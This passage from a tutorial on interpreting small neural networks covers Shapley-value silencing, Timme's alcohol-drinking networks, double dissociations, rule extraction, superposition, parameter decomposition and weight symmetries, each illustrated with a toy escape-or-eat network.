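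In the example network with two copies of H1, performance is the number of correct responses out of eight. With every hidden unit silenced, the network always waits, which is correct for three stimuli. H2 adds one more correct response, and one or both copies of H1 add four. If H1a is silenced before H1b, performance doesn't change, because H1b is still active. If H1a is silenced after H1b, the network loses four correct responses. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so H1a's score is the average of 0 and 4, which is 2.

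| Unit | Responses lost when silenced alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| H1a | 0 | 2 |
| H1b | 0 | 2 |
| H2 | 1 | 1 |

The scores add up to 5, the difference between eight correct responses with all the units and three with none. Interchangeable units get equal scores, and a unit that never makes a difference gets 0. When there are too many combinations to try, one can estimate the scores from a random sample of orders, as Fakhar and Hilgetag did with 1,000 orders.

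They also measure how two units interact by scoring the pair as a single unit, then subtracting each unit's score when the other is silent. For H1a and H1b this gives 4 − 4 − 4 = −4, and the negative result means that the two units perform the same function. For H1a and H2 it gives 3 − 2 − 1 = 0, so these two work independently.

Fakhar and Hilgetag tested the method on a small network evolved to play the arcade game Space Invaders. The network had 12 inputs and six possible actions, and it scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play. One of its output units stood for "no action". Silencing this unit, which removed all 11 of its connections, had almost no effect. But cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other single connection in the network.

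This happened because one of the inputs excites the "no action" unit, and the unit's negative connection to itself limits its activity. Without that negative connection, the network chooses "no action" too often and the player stands still. Cutting the input's connection to the unit as well restores performance. Neuroscientists call it the Sprague effect when a second injury repairs the damage from the first. The example network can show the same effect. Setting the weight from risk to H2 to 0 makes the network eat despite risk, and silencing H2 as well makes it wait again (though it then also refuses safe food).

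The "no action" unit ranked first by Shapley value, even though the intact network plays equally well without it. This is because the score averages the unit's effect over many networks in which other parts are already missing, typically with about half of the units silent. A high score therefore does not mean that the intact network needs the unit. Fakhar and Hilgetag acknowledge that the score also does not explain what the unit does. They found the mechanism by recording the activity of the units involved and examining their connections.

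Calculating a separate score for each response is more useful for a reading. In the example network, H1a and H1b each score 2 for escape and 0 for eating, while H2 scores 0 for escape and 1 for eating. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* for networks that recognise handwritten digits, and found that similar digits such as 4 and 9 relied on many of the same hidden units.

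Dixit and colleagues also compared each unit's score with the average size of its weights. In networks with up to about 50 hidden units and no penalty on large weights, there was almost no correlation. Choosing the units with the largest weights is therefore an unreliable way to find the highest-scoring ones in many small networks. With a penalty the correlation was high, which fits Hinton's experience that weight decay made a weight's size indicate how useful it was. The penalty also made networks rely more on their highest-scoring units. In networks with 200 hidden units, silencing the top 40 reduced accuracy to chance if the network was trained with a penalty, but only to about 50 per cent if it was trained without one.

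### Two thousand drinking networks

Timme's study of alcohol drinking, on which the example network is modelled, applied silencing and editing to a population of small networks. Each network has four inputs (danger, food, alcohol and risk), three tanh hidden units and four outputs (escape, eat, drink and wait). Its 31 parameters are 12 weights into the hidden units, 12 weights out of them and 7 biases. Timme trained 1,000 networks to drink despite a risk and another 1,000 to wait instead. Both groups learned to escape from danger, eat safe food and leave risky food alone. Random noise on the inputs made the task a little harder, and Timme kept only networks with error rates below 5 per cent.

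Timme first tried three standard methods from neuroscience.

- **Silencing.** Silencing unit 1 mainly impaired escape, unit 2 eating and unit 3 drinking. In the networks that avoided risky alcohol, silencing unit 3 also impaired eating.
- **Encoding.** This measures how much a unit's activity reveals about each stimulus and response. Unit 1 revealed most about danger and escape, unit 2 about risk and eating, and unit 3 about drinking. In the networks that drank despite risk, unit 3 revealed almost nothing about risk.
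- **Comparing parameters.** Six of the parameters that differed most between the two groups involved unit 3 or the outputs for drinking and waiting. In the networks that refrained, risk had a stronger connection to unit 3, while alcohol had a weaker one, as did unit 3 to the drink output. The biases also favoured waiting over drinking.

Timme concluded that the units' roles were not clearly separate, even though these results suggest a division of labour. Silencing one unit often caused small deficits in several responses, and most units carried some information about every stimulus and response. Setting silenced units to zero may have added to this overlap, because tanh units can be strongly negative during some responses, and zeroing a unit removes that influence too. The groups' hidden activity also differed most on trials with food, although both groups treated food in the same way. From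 these results, Timme could not tell which parameter to change to stop a network from drinking despite risk.

Timme changed one parameter at a time, leaving the other 30 as they were, and searched for the value that best reduced both risky drinking and *side effects*, meaning wrong responses on any other kind of trial. In 82.2 per cent of the networks, the best parameter to change was the weight from risk to unit 3, the counterpart of the weight from risk to H2 in the example network. In about 4.2 per cent of networks, no single change brought risky drinking below 10 per cent of the relevant trials, but changing two parameters reduced it further.

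Changing many other parameters could also stop risky drinking, but with side effects. Silencing unit 3 is a crude example, since it impairs drinking in general. Timme warns that animal experiments can mislead in the same way. Suppressing a group of neurons may stop a harmful behaviour, and so appear to reveal what controls it, while also disrupting behaviours that nobody tested.

The weight from risk to unit 3 was also the parameter that differed most between the two groups, but a difference between groups does not show that changing one weight will be enough. On average, changing one of the seven parameters that differed most worked much less well than changing this weight. When Timme retrained the networks to refrain and then applied only the largest of the resulting changes, risky drinking also fell much less than with the best single change from the search. Retraining spreads its corrections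 over many parameters, so the largest correction may not work alone.

The right new value for the weight also differed between networks. Its old value predicted the new one poorly, and applying the average change to every network did not reduce risky drinking. So even when a weight's role is clear, the correct edit depends on the other weights, just as H2's response to risk depends on the weight from food.

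Because searching is slow, Timme tested whether a statistical model could predict the right edit from a few measurements of a network. With only one measurement, a hidden unit's average activity on one kind of trial predicted the edit better than a single parameter did. With about five parameters, the predictions for the weight from risk to unit 3 were nearly as good as the search results. Timme suspects that activity will generally be the better guide when data are limited. This is plausible because activity combines several parameters in one number. On food trials, for example, unit 3's summed input is its weight from food plus its bias, apart from the noise. The advantage matters more for brains, where measurements are scarce, than for a small network, where anyone can calculate the activities from the recorded weights.

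### Matching units across networks

A researcher who claims that silencing "unit 3" impairs drinking in 1,000 networks has to know which unit is unit 3 in each, because the unit for drinking may come first in one network and last in another.

Timme described each hidden unit by eight numbers, its encoding of the four stimuli and the four responses. Timme reduced these to two with principal component analysis, then used k-means clustering to sort the units of all the networks in a group into three clusters. Within each network, Timme assigned units to clusters to minimize the overall distance. The cluster that best encoded escape became unit 1, whichever of the other two better encoded eating became unit 2, and the last became unit 3. Timme then reordered each network's weights and biases to match.

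This procedure makes some of the encoding results circular. Unit 1 encodes escape better than the others partly because it was numbered on that basis. The silencing results are stronger evidence because they were not used in the matching. It is generally safer to match units by one measure and test them by another.

Encoding also doesn't depend on the sign of a unit's output. A tanh unit that goes to −1 for danger carries as much information about danger as one that goes to +1, so two units with the same encoding value can have weights of opposite sign. Timme therefore used only the size of the weights for some comparisons between groups.

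### Double dissociations

In the example network, silencing H1 abolishes escape but not eating, and silencing H2 does the reverse. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a *double dissociation*. They have traditionally inferred that the brain has a separate module for each of two abilities when one patient has lost only the first and another has lost only the second.

Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, asked whether damage to a single network without built-in modules could produce the same pattern. Their network had 8 inputs, 16 hidden units and 8 outputs. For 224 of the 256 possible inputs, it had to copy the input to the output (the rule). For the other 32, which began with 0000 or 1111, it had to flip each of the last three bits (the exceptions).

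| Damage | Errors on the rule | Errors on the exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one hidden unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Remove a different hidden unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Cut one connection from input to hidden layer | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Cut a different connection of this kind | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| Shrink all weights | 0.0% | 96.9% |

Removing single units or connections produced double dissociations, although the network had about twice as many hidden units as it needed. Shrinking all the weights, by contrast, always damaged the exceptions first.

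Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* reviews work that he and Chater published in 1995, in which the double dissociations faded as the networks grew. Damage to larger networks no longer removed the rule while sparing the exceptions, and the exceptions were always lost first. Training pushes the output sums for regular items further past the threshold for a correct response, because many similar examples change the weights in the same direction. When damage shrinks the sums, the exceptions therefore tend to fail first, as they did in the reading-aloud network. In a small network, a response can depend on a single unit, so removing that unit can disrupt responses to either kind of item. Bullinaria estimates that avoiding such effects takes tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units.

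Some published results seem to contradict this. Virginia Marchman found in 1993 that irregular past tenses survived damage better than regular ones. But her network was trained on the irregular verbs up to 15 times as often, and Bullinaria reproduced the reversal by making irregular items 20 times as frequent. In 1995, David Plaut reported a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words in a network with several groups of hidden units. Damage to the connections from spelling to the hidden units mostly affected abstract words, while damage to a group of units that refined the meanings mostly affected concrete ones. Bullinaria thinks the disagreement with Plaut is about whether to call these two places modules.

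Chater later concluded that double dissociation is not, in general, a reliable way to discover the structure of a cognitive system. His warning concerns inferences from small networks to brains, or from patients to modules. For someone studying one particular small network, the double dissociation is still useful because it shows how much single units matter in that network, although it does not establish what those units do.

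Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, compared the effect of silencing each unit with a separate analysis of its activity. One of their networks had nine hidden units and classified logical arguments. Silencing one unit caused errors only on "if … then" arguments, and silencing another caused errors only on "not both … and" arguments. But the "if … then" unit also responded to "not both … and" arguments. The errors understated its role, probably because other units could compensate for its loss on those arguments.

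Silencing combinations of units instead of single units may restore double dissociations in larger networks. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) looks for sets of directions in the space of hidden activity, where removing one set impairs one task and removing another set impairs a different task. For example, the two copies of H1 both have activity 2 when danger is present and 0 otherwise, so their joint activity always lies along the direction in which the two rise together. Removing that direction sets both to 0 and prevents escape. Removing the direction in which one rises as the other falls changes nothing, because the copies never differ.

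*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a unit in a language model that distinguished function words such as "the" from content words. Silencing the unit's output had a negligible effect on the model's predictions, but removing the corresponding direction from the whole layer did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of the same size.

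## Writing the pathways down as rules or components

A reading that has survived silencing and editing is most useful in a form short enough to apply without running the network. For the example network, three lines are enough:

- Escape if there is danger.
- Eat if there is food, no risk and no danger.
- Otherwise wait.

These rules give the network's response to all eight stimuli. They are short because each hidden unit has a single role that can be described in a phrase. When roles are spread across several units, it may be better to split the weights into parts that don't have to match individual units.

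### Turning a unit into a condition

Suppose a unit has four inputs, A, B, C and D, each either 0 or 1. Their weights are 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 0.1, the bias is −3.2, and the unit comes on when its sum is above 0. The first three weights are nearly equal, so we can replace each with their average, 2.0. With k of A, B and C on, the sum is about 2k − 3.2, which is positive when k exceeds 1.6. The unit therefore comes on when at least 2 of A, B and C are on.

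We can check the approximation with the inputs closest to the threshold on each side. The weakest pair, B and C, gives a sum of 0.7, so the unit is on. The strongest single input together with D gives 2.1 + 0.1 − 3.2 = −1.0, so the unit is off. The condition is therefore right for all 16 combinations, and D never changes whether the unit is on.

A condition of the form "at least M of these N" is much shorter than the equivalent list of "and" rules. "At least 2 of 3" replaces three such rules, and "at least 8 of 16" replaces 12,870.

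A negative weight means that the absence of the input helps to turn the unit on. Since −2R equals 2(1 − R) − 2, we can rewrite the sum into H2 as

2F + 2(1 − R) + 2(1 − D) − 4

This is positive only when all three of "food", "no risk" and "no danger" hold, which is the rule for eating.

*Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1991) presents a method for turning a network's weights into rules. The method groups each unit's weights by size and replaces every weight with its group's average. It then drops the groups that cannot affect whether the unit turns on, readjusts the biases, and writes one rule per unit. On problems from molecular biology, the rules were nearly as accurate as the networks. But these networks had started from rules supplied by experts, which probably made their weights easier to group.

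The method also assumes that a unit is either on or off. A hidden ReLU unit with two incoming weights of 1 sends 1 when one input is on and 2 when both are. If the output unit turns on only when it receives more than 1.5, it responds only when both inputs are on. The condition "at least 1 of 2" describes when the hidden unit is on, but doesn't distinguish one active input from two, so it can't predict the output. Such a unit needs a separate condition for each level of activity.

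### Matching weights to templates

Grouping weights by eye becomes unreliable when they are less tidy. In 1999 Alexander and Mozer, in *Template-Based Procedures for Neural Network Interpretation*, proposed comparing a unit's weights with the ideal weights for each possible rule. If we code inputs as +1 and −1, the template for "at least M of these N" has

- a weight of p for each of the N inputs, or −p if the rule requires the input to be absent
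- a weight of 0 for every other input
- a bias of p(1 + N − 2M)

The only adjustable number is p, and least squares gives its best value directly. The chosen rule is the one whose template is closest to the actual weights.

Recoding the inputs of the four-input unit halves its weights to 1.05, 0.95, 1.0 and 0.05 and changes its bias to −0.15, without changing its responses. The template for "at least 2 of A, B, C" has a bias of 0 and fits best when p = 1, with a squared distance of 0.03. The next best rule, "at least 3 of 4", has a squared distance of 0.98.

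For a unit with 16 inputs, like those in a network that Alexander and Mozer trained on voting records, there are about 459 million rules of this kind. Only 136 of them need to be compared, because for any given N and M, the best rule uses the N inputs whose weights are largest in absolute value.

### Rules for one stimulus at a time

One can also write a rule for each stimulus and combine the rules. Seidel and Borghoff (2025), in *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks*, build decision trees this way. They run the network on a stimulus and keep the hidden units that contribute enough to the response. For each of these units, they keep the inputs that contribute enough to it. This gives one path through a decision tree, with an edge for each hidden unit kept. With more hidden layers, they repeat the procedure and replace each edge with a path of its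 own. A stricter cut-off makes the paths shorter but omits more of the units and inputs that contribute to the response.

This procedure gives the wrong rule for the example network if we apply it strictly. When only food is present, H2 contributes 4 to Eat, and food is the only input that contributes to H2, so the path is "food, so eat". This leaves out the condition that risk and danger must be absent, because an input of 0 contributes 0 however large its weight is. As a rule, the path would make the tree eat even when food comes with risk. To fix this, we can also record any input that is 0 but has a large weight into a unit on the path.

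### Fidelity and length

A rule set's *fidelity* is the share of stimuli for which it gives the network's response, whether or not that response is correct. Longer rule sets can have higher fidelity. If D's weight in the four-input unit were 1.25 instead of 0.1, D with A or with C would turn the unit on, but D with B would not. One could then choose between three rules:

| Rule | Combinations right, out of 16 |
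|---|---|
| At least 2 of A, B, C | 14 |
| At least 2 of A, B, C, D | 15 |
| At least 2 of A, B, C, or D together with A or C | 16 |

A table of every stimulus and its response always has perfect fidelity but explains nothing. At the other extreme, the additive rule for the balance-scale network is a single comparison with only 92 per cent fidelity.

A single fidelity figure doesn't show which parts of the network's behaviour the rules leave out. If we delete the rule for eating from the three lines that describe the example network, the other two still get seven of the eight stimuli right, even though a whole behaviour is missing. If we keep that rule but delete its condition about risk, we also get seven right, but lose the network's caution. Fidelity also depends on how often each stimulus appears. If half the trials presented food alone, the version without the eating rule would fall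 to about 50 per cent. A fidelity figure therefore needs a description of the stimuli used to measure it.

A rule set can also match a network's accuracy without matching its responses. If each is right on 90 per cent of stimuli, they can still disagree on as many as 20 per cent.

### How hard explanations are to compute

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, asked how the work of answering questions about a model grows with its size. They considered models whose inputs and outputs are 0 or 1, and questions about a single response.

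One such question is how few inputs would have to change to alter the response. For food with risk, the answer is one, since removing the risk makes the example network eat. Another is which input values are enough to guarantee the response. The smallest such set is called a *sufficient reason*. For food with risk, it is "risk present and danger absent", because the network then waits whether or not there is food. A third is how many stimuli lead to a given response when some inputs are fixed. With food present, one of the four possible stimuli leads to eating.

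| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs alter the response? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Does a set of input values guarantee the response? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Is there such a set with at most k values? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many stimuli get this response? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

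Decision diagrams are decision trees whose branches may rejoin. "Fast" means the running time grows only as a power of the model's size. For the other entries, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Σ₂ᵖ-complete and #P-complete problems are probably even harder than NP-complete ones.

These results limit what rule extraction can achieve. If a fast procedure could turn every network into an equivalent decision tree, we could answer the first question for any network by converting it and checking the tree, which would solve an NP-complete problem quickly. So unless P = NP, every procedure that derives decision trees from networks is slow for some networks or sometimes produces a tree that responds differently from the network.

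Barceló and colleagues also proved that some questions are harder to answer about deep networks than about shallow ones. They don't claim that their measure captures what people find understandable. The results concern the worst case as models grow. A computer can go through all of the possible stimuli for a network with 20 binary inputs, which number about a million, but not the about 10³⁰ for a network with 100.

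### Three features in two units

Rules like those above describe one unit at a time, so each rule is only as clear as its unit's role. A network can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own pattern of activity across the units. This is called *superposition*, and it works when the features rarely occur together.

Suppose two hidden units have to carry three features, each 0 or 1. The hidden units pass on their sums unchanged, and each feature adds a fixed pair of numbers to their activity:

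- Feature 1 adds (1, 0).
- Feature 2 adds (−0.5, 0.87).
- Feature 3 adds (−0.5, −0.87).

On a graph, these are three arrows of length 1, with 120 degrees between each pair. Each of three ReLU output units uses a different feature's pair of numbers as its weights. When feature 1 is present alone, the first output unit receives 1 and the other two receive −0.5, which their ReLUs turn into 0. These outputs are correct, as are those for feature 2 or 3 alone. When features 1 and 2 are both present, each of their output units receives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and every output is 0.

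Neither unit in this network stands for a feature, so silencing them one at a time gives a confusing picture. Silencing the first removes feature 1, while features 2 and 3 still produce 0.75. Silencing the second leaves feature 1 unharmed, but features 2 and 3 each turn on the output units for both features at 0.25, so they can't be told apart.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a unit can respond to several unrelated things, which is called *polysemanticity*, without superposition. For example, two features that don't line up with individual units could add (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) to two units. Both units would respond to both features, but the two vectors are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, and there are enough units for both.

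### Splitting weights into parts

*Parameter decomposition* looks for the parts of a network in its weights without assuming that they line up with units. In the rose-and-steak network, where every non-zero weight serves both associations, splitting each weight into two numbers separates them. If a and b are the looks of the rose and the steak, and p and q are their smells, the weight matrix is

W = ¼ p aᵀ + ¼ q bᵀ

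p aᵀ is a table of the products of each number in p with each number in a. The first part responds to the look of a rose and produces its smell, and the second does the same for a steak. When the rose is present, the second part produces exactly zero, so removing it doesn't change the output.

But the same matrix also equals

W = ⅛ (p + q)(a + b)ᵀ + ⅛ (p − q)(a − b)ᵀ

This is also a sum of two simple parts, but the rose needs both, and removing the second would leave a smell halfway between rose and steak. Both splits fit the weights equally well. The first is better because each stimulus needs only one part.

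Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, turn this preference into a training procedure. The original network stays fixed, and the procedure learns the parts as follows:

1. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of parts like p aᵀ, each of which reads one pattern from the sending units and writes one pattern to the receiving units. There can be more parts than units, so features in superposition can each have their own.
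2. It puts whatever the parts fail to cover into a remainder and penalises a large one. The parts and the remainder always add up to the original weights.
3. For each input, a helper network gives every part an importance between 0 and 1. A penalty keeps the importances low, so that each input needs few parts.
4. It multiplies each part by a factor between its importance and 1, runs the network with these altered weights, and penalises any change in the output. A part with importance 1 stays as it is, while one with importance 0 can have any strength, including none.
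5. It adds a penalty for parts that are important for many inputs, which helps to separate different jobs that ended up in the same part.

The factors in step 4 are partly random. The 2026 version, *adversarial parameter decomposition*, also searches for the factors that change the output most. Parts count as unused only if removing any combination of them leaves the output nearly unchanged, because removing them all at once is too weak a test.

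The example network shows why. Suppose H2's weights from food and from risk belong to separate parts. When both stimuli are present, removing both parts leaves H2 at 0, and the network still waits. Removing only the risk part makes the network eat. The stricter test therefore counts both parts as important for this stimulus, although neither lies on an active path.

A decomposition could also keep all of H2's incoming weights together as one part. For food with risk, this part adds 0 to H2 at any strength, so it counts as unused. This decomposition is valid and needs fewer parts, but the cancellation is hidden inside one of them, so someone who wants to know why the network waits would still have to read that part's weights.

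### How well decomposition works

Researchers can test the method on toy models whose mechanisms they already know. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, it can find these mechanisms even when they are in superposition or don't line up with single units.

In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) used a toy model in which the full method finds 100 mechanisms in the first weight matrix, one for each input feature. Their *targeted* version explains only the inputs the researcher chooses and leaves everything else in a catch-all part, which stays switched on for other inputs. With three of the 100 features as targets, it recovered exactly the three mechanisms that process them. It took about 500 training steps instead of 2,500, and room for five parts was enough, whereas the full method needs room for at least 100.

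The results are less clean in language models, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 parts in use, of which an average of 205 mattered for any one token (a word or piece of a word). Running the model on only the parts that mattered raised its prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, from 2.71 to about 2.94. This increase is significant because the original model had reached the same error after about 12 per cent of its training.

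The decomposition also failed when the search for damaging factors ran longer. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160, by which point the predictions had collapsed. An increase this large casts doubt on whether all the "unused" parts really are unused, although Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable. The example network does not need such a search, because one can try every combination of a few parts.

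The targeted version gives stronger evidence because its parts allowed precise edits. In a 12-layer model, Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for the parts that complete "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd", both common lines of Python. They swapped the output patterns of two pairs of parts, and the model then gave each library the other's abbreviation. Its predictions for most other text hardly changed. This was a real test because the training procedure had not optimised for swaps, but Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge that it was an easy one because the completions are short and memorised. They also warn that the method may find only some of a network's redundant mechanisms for a task, just as silencing one unit at a time missed the two copies of H1.

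Larger models remain difficult to decompose. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, decomposed single weight matrices from three pretrained models. To test whether the parts made sense, they showed a language model four examples that activated one part and one example from another part, and asked it to pick the odd one out. In a model with two billion parameters, the adversarial method's parts scored 0.20, no better than guessing, while their own method's parts scored 0.62. A weight matrix can be decomposed in many ways, and their method chooses among them by tying each part to a feature of the recorded activity.

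### The case for single units

Parameter decomposition is worth the effort only if single units are poor components. Several results from 2026 suggest that single units are often adequate in language models, where they are the neurons (hidden units) of the small feedforward network inside each layer.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues studied how a model with eight billion parameters chooses between singular and plural verbs. They kept the neurons with the most influence on the choice and held the others at their average activity. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice, and about 200 reproduced its preference almost perfectly. The number of neurons needed was as small as the number of features needed from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break activity down into interpretable features.

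Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the outputs of the feedforward networks instead of the hidden units. Circuits made from those outputs were about 100 times larger. Arora and colleagues suggest that hidden units work better because the activation function acts on each of them separately, which makes features more likely to align with individual units.

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went further and argued that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In one model with 32 billion parameters, roughly 90 per cent of these halves had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Many apparent mixtures turned out to be extensions of a single job. For example, one neuron first detected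 the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how weak activity is treated and what counts as one thing.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examines what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron responds to both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, which seem unrelated, but in both cases it promotes the word "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, though most represented something related to the fact.

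These studies use different tests of whether a neuron is a good part. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that a unit can pass one test and fail another. For example, the "John" neuron fails if its inputs have to be related, but passes if it only needs to have a single effect. Arora and colleagues' result concerns what a group of neurons can do, so it does not require any single neuron to have a clear meaning.

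There is also evidence against using single neurons as the components. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an older image-recognition network, explanations based on single neurons were less complete and harder to understand than those based on principal components. The number of neurons involved can also be large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) compared 23 language models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number of them. The largest model in one family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

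The most relevant disagreement for small networks is about what happens when units are scarce. The superposition account predicts that unrelated features will share units. Cammarata trained versions of an image-recognition network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found instead that units in the smaller ones covered broader categories, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car. Units in Hinton's family-tree network also represent broad features, such as generation, rather than single people. But those people had a lot in common, whereas the three features in the two-unit example have nothing in common, so there is no broader category for a unit to represent.

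## Why one network can support several readings

The two sides of the dispute over single units and learned components agree on the weights but disagree about how to divide them up. Several readings can also arise because networks with different weights can compute the same function, and because networks trained on the same associations can implement them differently. Even when every weight is fixed, several explanations of one network can pass the usual tests.

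### Different weights, same function

A *function-preserving change* alters the weights but leaves every response the same. In the example network, we can swap H1 and H2 as long as each unit keeps its own incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. The output units only add up contributions, so the order doesn't matter.

We can also rescale H1, like any ReLU unit, by giving it a weight of 4 from danger and 1 to Escape instead of 2 and 2. Any positive factor c works, because ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z).

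| Version | Unit that drives Escape | Weight from D | Weight to Escape | Activity for danger | Path product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | First | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Units swapped | Second | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| H1 rescaled | First | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The table of summed path products, W2 W1, is the same in all three versions. Danger therefore raises Escape with a path product of 4 in every version, but "the first hidden unit drives escape" is true for only one ordering of the hidden units. The effect of an edit can also depend on the version. Halving the weight to Escape lowers Escape to 2 in every version, but setting that weight to 1 lowers Escape in the original and does nothing in the rescaled network.

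Tanh units allow a sign flip but not rescaling. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves its contribution unchanged. *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023) notes that the same holds for other odd activation functions, such as the sine. After the flip, a unit that output +1 for danger outputs −1, so "this unit comes on for danger" isn't a stable description either. The path products again stay the same. A sigmoid unit with outgoing weight a can also be flipped if we add a to the output's bias, because a σ(z) = a − a σ(−z).

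In 1992 the mathematician Héctor Sussmann proved that reordering and sign flips are the only such changes for tanh networks with one hidden layer and no superfluous units. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, states the theorem for a network with one input and one output:

f(x) = d + sum over hidden units i of a_i tanh(b_i x + c_i)

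Such a network has more hidden units than it needs exactly when one of these conditions holds:

- A unit has an outgoing weight of 0.
- A unit has an incoming weight of 0, so its activity is constant.
- Two units have the same incoming weight and bias.
- Two units have incoming weights and biases that are equal in size but opposite in sign.

If none of them holds, the network is *irreducible*, and any other irreducible network that computes the same function has the same units, possibly in a different order and with some signs flipped. The proof works because tanh curves with different incoming weights and biases are linearly independent, apart from sign flips. If two networks compute the same function, subtracting one from the other gives zero everywhere. A unit in one network without a counterpart in the other would leave a curve that nothing could cancel, so every unit must have a counterpart.

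An irreducible network with n tanh units therefore has 2^n × n! equivalent versions. That is 48 for the three hidden units in Timme's drinking networks and about 3.7 billion for ten units. *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output* (Fefferman and Markel, 1993) extended the uniqueness result to tanh networks with many layers, with some technical exceptions.

Superfluous units allow far more freedom in choosing weights. If two copies of H1, H1a and H1b, replace the original, their weights to Escape can be any two numbers that add up to 2. With weights of 1 and 1, either copy can still trigger Escape when the other is silenced. With 5 and −3, silencing H1a makes Escape −6, so the network waits, while silencing H1b raises Escape to 10. When intact, the two networks give identical outputs for every stimulus, so a network's function does not determine the results of silencing its units.

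Farrugia-Roberts gives a procedure for testing whether two tanh networks compute the same function. It removes units with no outgoing weight, folds constant units into the output bias, and merges units that are copies or mirror images of each other. It then flips signs to make the incoming weights positive and sorts the units. Two networks compute the same function exactly when the procedure produces the same list of numbers for both. Training rarely produces exact copies, so the user must also decide how similar two units must be before merging them.

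Sussmann's theorem requires the outputs to agree over a continuous range of inputs. Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026), in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold*, explain that any small open region is enough, because tanh is so smooth that two networks must agree everywhere if they agree on that region. A list of separate stimuli is not enough, however long. In the example network (which uses ReLUs, but the point is the same), we can change the weight from risk to H2 from −2 to −4 without changing the output for any of the eight stimuli. The path product from risk to Eat changes from −4 to −8. If we present food with a risk of 0.5, the original network eats and the altered one waits. The responses to a few stimuli therefore don't determine the path products, even though reordering, rescaling and sign flips leave those products unchanged.

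### Same associations, different solutions

Training adjusts weights to fit a list of stimuli, so it can also produce networks that differ by more than a reordering. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much the weights of a linear network with one hidden layer can vary while still fitting the stimuli. If weight matrices W1 and W2 solve a task, then so do Q W1 and W2 Q⁻¹ for any invertible matrix Q, because Q and its inverse cancel. Suppose that two hidden units have activities h1 and h2 and each drives one output. We can replace them with units for h1 + h2 and h1 − h2, and recover the outputs as half the sum and half the difference of the new activities. The outputs are the same as before, but each new unit mixes the roles of the original two.

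ReLUs remove much of this freedom. If h1 is 0 and h2 is 2, the new units receive 2 and −2, and the ReLU turns the −2 into 0. The first output then becomes 1 instead of 0. But ReLU networks still allow more changes than reordering and rescaling units. One can add a hidden unit with no outgoing weight, duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, or change the incoming weights in ways that don't affect the output for any training stimulus.

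Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They then adjusted its weights until the hidden activities for 1,024 of the images, plotted together, formed a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label. They also scrambled which images had similar hidden activity, using changes that preserved the network's function exactly. Hidden activity can therefore change completely while behaviour stays the same. They showed the converse in linear networks, where changing only the output weights alters the function but leaves hidden activity unchanged.

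This is a problem for researchers who compare networks, or brains, by their hidden activity. In the linear case, Braun and colleagues tested how well one network's hidden activity predicted another's. The predictions were slightly better for networks with the same function, but they depended more on the kind of solution than on the function.

Someone made the elephant network on purpose, however, and ordinary training is unlikely to find it. Braun and colleagues asked what would favour a hidden layer that reflects the task. Good performance on new stimuli does not require one, and neither does robustness to noise in the inputs. Robustness to noise in the weights does. H1 shows why. When danger is present, Escape is the product of H1's two weights, w1 and w2. If small random errors with variance v affect both weights, the variance of Escape is about

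v (w1² + w2²)

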